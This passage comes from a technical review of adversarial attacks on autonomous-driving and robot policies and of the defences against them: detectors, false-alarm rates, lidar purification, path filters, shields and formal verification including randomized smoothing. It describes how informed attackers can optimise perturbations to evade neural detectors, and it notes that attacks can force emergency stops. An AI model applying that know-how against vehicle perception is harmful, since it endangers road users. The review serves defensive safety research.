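where $L$ grows as the policy's output approaches the attacker's goal, $D$ is the detector's alarm score and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can usually compute a gradient for $D$ as easily as for $L$. A high detection rate against unaware attackers is therefore almost no evidence of protection against informed ones.

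Sahu and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about AD². They argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which are hard to produce in a noisy environment. This argument is reasonable for blur and coloured strips, but it doesn't cover the ghost objects, which the attacker adds digitally and can adjust pixel by pixel.

More recent tests with informed attackers have mostly involved patches and object detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that such attackers could substantially bypass existing defences, although PAD was largely unaffected. SAC failed easily. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a patch detector and an attack designed to evade it. The attack didn't target two older detectors, Jedi and Themis, but they still performed far worse against it than their own papers had reported for informed attackers.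 SpaNN performed better because patches that were harder to detect also became less harmful.

Unpredictability seems to help a defence. *AdROD* (2026) presents an object detector for driving that generates varying versions of its own weights, so an attacker needs one patch that works on many versions. It withstood attacks that accounted for the changing weights. But randomness isn't enough, since Carlini and Wagner also defeated detectors that used it. One weakness of the SpaNN and AdROD tests is that the people who designed the defence also designed the attack.

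### Seventy-two false alarms an hour

A detector that runs 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly raises the alarm in 0.1% of them, the result is

$$20 \times 3600 \times 0.001 = 72$$

false alarms an hour, or one every 50 seconds. Nobody could use a car that stopped each time.

AD² raised no false alarms, but its test included only 1,780 clean samples. If the samples were independent, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. At 20 checks a second, that rate would produce about 120 false alarms an hour. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes an early detector that predicted 77% of simulated crashes and road departures up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If that rate were per check, it would produce 720 false alarms an hour at the same checking frequency.

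Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms before acting. If false alarms occurred independently at a rate of 0.1%, three in a row would happen about once in 14,000 hours. But an attacker who blurs every eleventh frame, as Sahu and colleagues did, would never trigger three in a row. A rule that requires three alarms within two seconds would raise a false alarm about every 19 hours and detect this attack after 1.1 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 11 metres.

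False alarms come in clusters. A low sun can disturb every frame for minutes, and counting alarms cannot distinguish this from a continuous attack. The car may need to slow down in either case, so whether the policy can still drive matters more for safety than whether someone caused the problem.

### Cleaning the input

Instead of raising an alarm, a program can try to remove the perturbation before the policy receives the data. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, did this for a network that labels each lidar point as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They arrange the distances as an image $Y_n$ and look for a cleaned version $Y_r$ that minimises

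$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|Y_n - Y_r\|^2 + \lambda R(Y_r) + \mu\|\nabla_h Y_r\|^2.$$

The first term keeps the result close to the measurements. The second uses a learned function $R$ to favour realistic scans, and the third penalises jumps between neighbouring distances. A small network carries out five steps of this calculation.

On a dataset recorded on a university campus, the labelling score was 0.527 on clean scans and 0.344 under the strongest attack. Cleaning the attacked scans raised the score to 0.451, recovering 58% of the loss. A competing method with 5 million parameters reached 0.438. The cleaning network has 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million for the labelling network, and the team ran it on a demonstration vehicle.

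The experiment measured labels and did not test driving. The attack also targeted only the labelling network, whereas an attacker who knew about the cleaning steps could include them in the search. Smoothing also has a more basic limit, because a false object with a realistic shape looks like valid data. Smoothing can flatten the 3-centimetre zigzag in the earlier example of a robot facing a wall, but smoothing strong enough to remove a realistic false object may also remove a real pole.

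Simple cleaning of camera images has given mixed results. Bouzidi and colleagues applied smoothing, random noise and colour changes to images that DERAIL had perturbed. Smoothing helped DiffusionDrive the most, reducing its collision rate from 44.3% to 27.2%, but the rate on unperturbed images was 0.9%. Smoothing did not help GTRS-DP, whose collision rate went from 54.1% to 54.7%. Random noise raised the rate for GTRS-Dense from 37.3% to 41.2%.

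### Which data to trust

A detector can also check whether measurements are physically plausible. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts where objects should be from their earlier motion and flags lidar detections that don't fit. The paper left attacks lasting several frames to future work. A phantom car that moves realistically might evade this check, much as a slowly moving false wall got past the filters of SLAM programs.

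A car can check its own perception against data from other vehicles, but that data may be false. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) studied cars that share maps of occupied space. An informed attacker can fake a map that agrees with everyone else's, so comparing the maps doesn't stop the attack. A car using only its own map still detected 24% to 78% of the errors, depending on the attack.

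The benefit of an independent sensor is clearest in Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They ran openpilot in a simulator, using a version in which a network plans the car's path from camera images. They imitated the effect of patches by changing the network's outputs. One attack made the car ahead seem farther away, another bent the steering, and a third combined the two. Without any safety measure, every run ended in an accident. The table shows how many accidents each measure prevented:

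| Safety measure | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic brake using the deceived data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Automatic brake with an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Learned backup controller with correct data | 33% | 40% | 23% |

The automatic brake divides the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed to get the time to collision. With a true gap of 15 metres and a closing speed of 9 m/s, the time is 1.7 seconds. The attack adds 38 metres to the measured gap at that range, so a brake that uses the corrupted data calculates 5.9 seconds.

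A backup controller can drive badly even with correct data. Under the false-distance attack, the learned controller prevented nearly all collisions with the car ahead, but 66% of runs ended with the car out of its lane or hitting a vehicle beside it, compared with 17.5% without any safety measure.

Adding safety measures can also make things worse. Under the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver, automatic brake and a limit on extreme commands together prevented only 50% to 52%. The conflict is probably between the driver and the limit, because those two prevented only 38% without the brake, and adding the brake improved the result. Chen, Xiao and colleagues instead blame the brake because it overrides the driver.

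Steering errors leave little time to react. A simulated driver who reacted within one second prevented 77.5% of the accidents caused by false steering, compared with 40% for one who took 3.5 seconds. These drivers followed fixed rules, so real people may do better or worse.

### Checking a path before driving it

A path filter tests the planned path and replaces it if it looks dangerous. The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as a high-performance controller paired with a simpler, verified one that takes over when safety is at risk. A filter may check whether the path would cause a collision, leave the road or make a later fallback manoeuvre impossible.

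To check a path, the filter needs the positions and speeds of nearby road users, a prediction of their movements, the edges of the road and the car's own position. It also needs an estimate of how hard the car can brake. At 15 m/s, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 19 metres, but on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² it needs 28 metres. A filter that assumes 6 m/s² on the wet road could approve a path that ends in a crash.

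The source of this information determines how much protection the filter gives. If an attack makes a planner choose a path through a stopped van, as in the earlier example, a filter that uses lidar would detect the van and reject the path. A filter that gets its object list from the attacked camera would approve the path if the attack has also hidden the van. InterFuser's safety controller has this weakness, whereas the GPS rules in TCP and NEAT use a separate signal.

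Bouzidi and colleagues recommend a filter for the planners that DERAIL defeated, but they didn't test one. The best recent evidence comes from unfamiliar scenes without an attacker. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a filter to existing planners and scores each path for collisions, road departures and progress. In CARLA, the results for the planner SparseDriveV2 were:

| Added to the planner | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
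|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Path filter | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Filter with better scene data | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Filter, better scene data and recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with true scene data from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The filter alone prevented most collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes successfully because it often had no alternative to the rejected path. The scene data improved partly because comparing camera and lidar removed false objects and added missed ones. A vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing an obstacle, and the filter checks the resulting path. These manoeuvres got the car moving again but also led to some extra collisions.

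SparseDriveV2 uses only cameras, so some of the improvement may come from adding lidar. Even so, the difference that true scene data makes shows how much a filter depends on accurate information. Recovery decisions also take seconds, and a car at 10 m/s travels ten metres each second, so it has to brake before it plans a way around the obstacle.

On a smaller set of routes, six other safety systems each reduced the same planner's success rate, from 63.8% to between 46% and 61%. The system with the lowest rate slowed the car whenever the scores of the candidate paths were uncertain, which might seem a natural defence against DERAIL. In one example with another system, the car braked for an obstacle, then stood still until time ran out.

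### When stopping is the harm

Many fallback plans end with the car stopped. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that stopping might itself cause a collision if other road users don't behave as expected.

Stopping can also be the attacker's goal, as with the patches Wong and colleagues used to stop CARLA agents. A detector that triggers an emergency stop makes this kind of attack easier. The attacker only has to set off the detector instead of misleading the driving policy, and a conspicuous patch may be enough to do that.

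Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the one in front brakes at 6 m/s² because of a false alarm. It stops in 33 metres. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car needs 63 metres to stop, so it hits the first unless the gap was at least 30 metres. If the first car brakes at 2 m/s² instead, it stops in 100 metres, and the driver behind has plenty of room.

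But gentle braking takes ten seconds, and the car has to steer throughout. Even a constant steering error of 1° would take it out of its lane long before it stopped. A gentle stop is therefore safe only if the car can still find its lane with a sensor the attack doesn't affect and nothing is blocking the road within those 100 metres. Sahu and colleagues suggest a backup controller that parks the car safely after an alarm, but leave it to future work.

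The right response also depends on the vehicle. An indoor robot at 0.4 m/s can stop almost anywhere without danger, so its designers can accept a sensitive detector and frequent false alarms. For a car on a motorway, it makes more sense to start with a milder response, such as slowing slightly and leaving a larger gap, and to brake hard only when an independent sensor confirms an obstacle.

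## Proving that a policy tolerates an error

A certificate is a proof that a policy's output keeps a stated property for every input within the perturbation budget. It can prove that a policy is safe, which a failed attack can't, because an attack shows only that the worst-case error is at least as large as the one it found. The proof calculates an upper limit on the worst-case error. This limit is often too pessimistic, so a policy that fails to get a certificate may still be safe.

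### Intervals through one layer

Suppose a tiny policy measures 2.0 metres of free space to the left and 1.9 metres to the right, and each reading may be wrong by 0.1 metres. The true left distance $L$ is then between 1.9 and 2.1, and the right distance $R$ between 1.8 and 2.0. The policy computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, L - R), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, L + R - 3), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2,$$

and stops the robot if $y$ rises above −0.5. The operation $\max(0, \cdot)$ is called a ReLU, and many networks contain thousands of them.

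$L - R$ lies between $1.9 - 2.0 = -0.1$ and $2.1 - 1.8 = 0.3$, so $h_1$ is between 0 and 0.3. In the same way, $h_2$ is between 0.7 and 1.1. The output $y$ therefore lies between $0 - 1.1 = -1.1$ and $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. Since −0.4 is above the threshold, these intervals don't rule out a false stop.

In fact, no false stop is possible, because the true maximum of $y$ is −0.6. The interval calculation combined $h_1 = 0.3$ with $h_2 = 0.7$, which can't occur together. $h_1$ reaches 0.3 only when $L = 2.1$ and $R = 1.8$, and $h_2$ is then 0.9.

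A better method keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. When a ReLU's input runs from −0.1 to 0.3, its output never rises above the straight line between the two ends, so $h_1 \le 0.75(L - R) + 0.075$. Substituting this gives

$$y \le 3.075 - 0.25L - 1.75R,$$

which is at most −0.55. This proves that no error within the budget causes a false stop.

Each such line adds some slack, which grows with the budget and the size of the network. Calculating the exact worst case avoids this slack, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

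### The action with the best worst case

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such bounds to choose a robot's actions as it moved. Their network estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, which is the total reward the robot can expect from then on. An ordinary robot picks the action with the highest value in the situation it observes. Theirs picks

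$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_{\|s - s_{\text{obs}}\| \le \varepsilon} Q_l(s,a),$$

where $s_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed situation and $Q_l$ is a guaranteed lower bound on the value.

Suppose "forward" is worth between 2 and 10, depending on where an obstacle really is, and "turn" is worth between 5 and 6. If forward is worth 8 with the obstacle where the sensors place it, an ordinary robot drives forward. A cautious robot, which picks the action with the best worst case, turns because turning is worth at least 5 and forward may be worth only 2. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) added a limit on how much worse the cautious choice can be than the best action. In this example, the limit is $10 - 5 = 5$.

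In simulation, a robot moving at 1 m/s chose among 11 changes of direction to get past another moving agent. Noise or an attack altered only the other agent's measured position. Collisions became rarer as $\varepsilon$ increased, and a small $\varepsilon$ reduced the reward only slightly when the measurements were correct. When $\varepsilon$ exceeded about 0.1 metres, however, the reward dropped sharply because the robot moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues think that the larger range of possible positions included situations unlike those in training, for which the network's values were inaccurate. The reward function may also have contributed, since it subtracted 0.25 for a collision but nothing for failing to arrive.

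The guarantee doesn't cover errors larger than the robot allows for. In one example, the robot allowed for an error of 0.1 metres in the measured position, but the actual error was up to 0.4 metres. The robot avoided the collision that the ordinary robot had, but the proof didn't guarantee that it would. The bounds also apply to the network's own estimates of an action's value, so if the network overestimates the value of a dangerous action, the guaranteed value can be too high as well.

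### Discarding policies that can collide

Verification can also help engineers choose among trained policies. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained 780 policies for a TurtleBot 3 robot, all of which succeeded in at least 96% of training runs. Each policy received the target's direction and distance, along with seven laser distance readings taken 30° apart. It could move the robot forward 5 centimetres or turn it 30° left or right.

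A verification program called Marabou then searched for inputs that would make the robot break any of six rules. Three were about collisions, such as the rule that the robot must not move forward if an obstacle is less than 18.5 centimetres ahead and the other directions are free. The other three prohibited endless turning on the spot. These checks look for a single unsafe input, while the Adversarial Rate measures the share of inputs that are unsafe.

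Of the 780 policies, 752 could break a collision rule and 778 broke at least one of the six rules. The team confirmed on a real robot that policies rejected by the checks misbehaved. One of the two remaining policies would drive forward with an obstacle just over 0.42 metres ahead. The other needed 0.88 metres to do so, so it might fail to reach a target close to an obstacle.

Even the two remaining policies don't have a complete guarantee. Amir and colleagues counted a wrong action as a violation only if the network scored it above the other actions by a set margin, so these policies might still choose a wrong action by a smaller margin.

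The team also used a gradient attack to search for collisions. It found 1,421 violations, while verification found 2,126. The attack started from only one point per search, and random restarts would probably have found more.

### Shields for unsafe regions

Engineers can keep an imperfect policy and add a shield, a program that checks each action against a formal rule and replaces unsafe ones. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a simple two-dimensional task called Particle World. Five policies had no collisions in 100 trials, but verification found unsafe inputs for all of them. A shield prevented every collision and changed only 5% to 11% of actions, but it made each run take 31 to 40 times as much computing time.

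The team therefore looked for the unsafe regions in advance. Their program splits the space of possible inputs into boxes and uses random samples to estimate which are safe. Marabou then checks the apparently safe boxes, and any that fail count as unsafe. While the robot moves, the shield runs only if the current input lies in an unsafe region.

| Task | Computing time, shield always on | Share of steps with shield on | Computing time, shield only where needed |
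|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 29–45% | 13–22 times |
| Mapless robot | 4.4–4.8 times | 1–62% | 1.5–3.6 times |

The formal checks took about two hours per policy for Particle World. The team skipped them for the mapless robot to save time, so the guarantee for that robot is only probabilistic.

Like a path filter, a shield can fail if it uses the same false measurements as the policy. Designers could widen the unsafe regions by the largest expected error, but the shield would then override the policy more often.

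### Why cameras are harder

The policies that Amir and colleagues checked have nine inputs and 32 ReLUs. NVIDIA's 2016 steering network has 39,600 inputs, and a network of that type has about 107,000 ReLUs. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues considered exact verification too slow to use during training, even for policies that use laser readings, so they estimated violations from random samples in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023). They wrote that image inputs would require further research.

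Besides the problem of size, engineers have to define the set of images that a proof covers. A limit on how much the pixels can change is easy to write down, but Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a limit large enough to include a night image also includes images that no camera could produce.

Researchers have no agreed formula for the set of all images of a scene with a sticker in it. Engineers could let every pixel in a fixed rectangle take any value, which would cover all possible stickers in that rectangle. But a real sticker could be anywhere, and its appearance varies with distance, light and camera. A proof that allowed for all of this would cover so many images that its bounds might be too wide to be useful.

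Researchers have therefore looked for smaller sets of possible errors to check. Everett and colleagues applied their method to the video game Pong, with four 84 by 84 pixel images as input. The attacker could only move the ball down by a few pixels, so they checked every possible position directly.

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) trained a network to compress 80 by 64 greyscale images into eight numbers and a decoder to turn the numbers back into images. They joined the decoder to a steering network and calculated bounds on the steering output over ranges of the eight numbers. Most checks took less than a second, about a tenth of the time needed to check the pixels directly.

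The largest network checked was ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers. It passed all five checks when brightness varied by up to 40%, but failed two when the limit was raised to 50%. A smaller NVIDIA-style network failed one check with a limit of 20%.

Some of these checks are weak. One requires only that the network never steers right on images that call for a left turn, so a network that barely turns left at a sharp bend would pass. The proof also covers only images that the decoder can produce, so it probably doesn't cover an image with an unfamiliar sticker.

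*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also uses a generative model of images, but offers a partly probabilistic guarantee to keep the calculation manageable. It describes verifying camera-based controllers as a major open challenge.

### Blending clear images with fog

Ghalan and colleagues reduced the disturbance to one number. They rendered each view in CARLA twice, in clear conditions and in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two images:

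$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{cond}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

The verification split the range of $s$ into 16 pieces and used CROWN, which computes straight-line bounds, to bound how far the steering could move in each piece. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The certificate strictly covers only blended images, not all intermediate weather, because a half-and-half blend may not look like half as much fog.

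To connect steering with lane keeping, the team used the bicycle model. At 9 m/s, a constant error of 0.84° uses up the car's 0.67 metres of room in 1.85 seconds. A policy received a certificate if its average steering error along the route stayed below 0.84° for every combination of strengths, even if the strength changed from one view to the next. The results were:

| Road and training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
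|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Highway, all conditions | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |
| City road, clear only | left lane, refused | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| City road, all conditions | stayed in lane, refused | stayed in lane, refused | stayed in lane, certified |

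The certificates matched the driving in ten of twelve cases. This is encouraging, but the team chose the 1.85 seconds by looking at when cars left their lane on the highway, so the city road is the fairer test. Two policies stayed in their lane on the city road but received no certificate. No single strength of fog or darkness pushed their average error past the limit, but some combinations of strengths along the road did. The test drives couldn't include such combinations because their fog was uniform.

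### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing doesn't require calculations inside the network, so engineers can apply it to very large models. A program adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c P\big(f(x+\xi) = c\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) summarises a theorem about randomized smoothing that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and returns the most common answer. If one answer is sufficiently more common than the others, no change to the input smaller than a certain radius can alter the result, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value.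 For an answer with probability $p$ above one half, the radius is at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy answers "brake" for 99% of the noisy copies. The radius is $0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$. For an image with 39,600 values, an attacker could change a single value by almost 59 brightness levels, or every value by about 0.3 levels, without changing the answer. DERAIL could change every value by 8 levels, which is 27 times the radius. Stronger noise increases the radius but also makes the road harder to recognise.

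In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended randomized smoothing to models that generate text by sorting their responses into classes, such as a service robot's commands. They calculated that 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies can be enough with little loss. At 99 milliseconds per run, the driving model Alpamayo-R1 would still need about ten seconds to process 100 copies one after another. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) instead trains policies to have a larger certified radius.

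Voting works well when a policy chooses among a few distinct commands. If a planner has 16,384 candidate paths, noise could split the votes among dozens of nearly identical ones, leaving none with a majority. Engineers could group the paths into "brake" and "continue", but the certificate would then cover only the choice of group, not the exact path.

None of these studies certified a planner like DiffusionDrive against pixel changes as large as DERAIL's.

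### From one output to a whole drive

Limiting the steering error in each frame isn't enough to keep a car in its lane, since even a constant error of 1° eventually takes it out. Ghalan and colleagues used the average error, but errors to the left and right cancel out. If a car steers 3° too far left for two seconds and then 3° too far right for two seconds, the average error is zero, but without correction the car is already 2.8 metres off course after the first two seconds.

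Ghalan and colleagues' results suggest that the average error misses some failures. In full fog on the city road, the average error of the policy trained on clear images was 0.69 times the limit, yet the car left its lane on every lap. The policy failed to get a certificate because the error reached 1.01 times the limit at a fog strength of 0.41. Ghalan and colleagues use this to explain the failed laps. Denying the certificate was correct, but the laps took place in full fog, so the error in weaker fog can't explain why the car left its lane.

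A proof for a whole drive has to show that the car stays within safe limits after every step. Suppose feedback removes 10% of the car's distance from the lane centre at each step, and a sensor error adds at most 5 centimetres. If the car starts within half a metre of the centre, its distance after one step is at most

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5 \text{ metres}.$$

The same argument applies to every later step, so the car never strays more than half a metre from the centre. With 0.8 metres of room on each side, the proof works as long as the error adds no more than 8 centimetres per step. If the error can add at most 5 centimetres but a loose calculation puts the maximum at 9, the proof fails although the car is safe.

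For a camera policy, the 5-centimetre limit would have to hold for every position and heading the car might reach, and for every allowed image from each. Ghalan and colleagues used images from fixed points along the route, so their bounds don't cover the images the camera would capture after the car drifted.

Amir and colleagues proved some properties over several steps, but only for a robot turning on the spot. Each turn was as large as the angle between neighbouring laser beams, so six of the seven readings moved over by one place and only one was new. Checking a single step usually took seconds, and checking two steps took minutes. Checking twelve steps, a full circle, usually took hours, and more than a quarter of these checks hit the 12-hour time limit.
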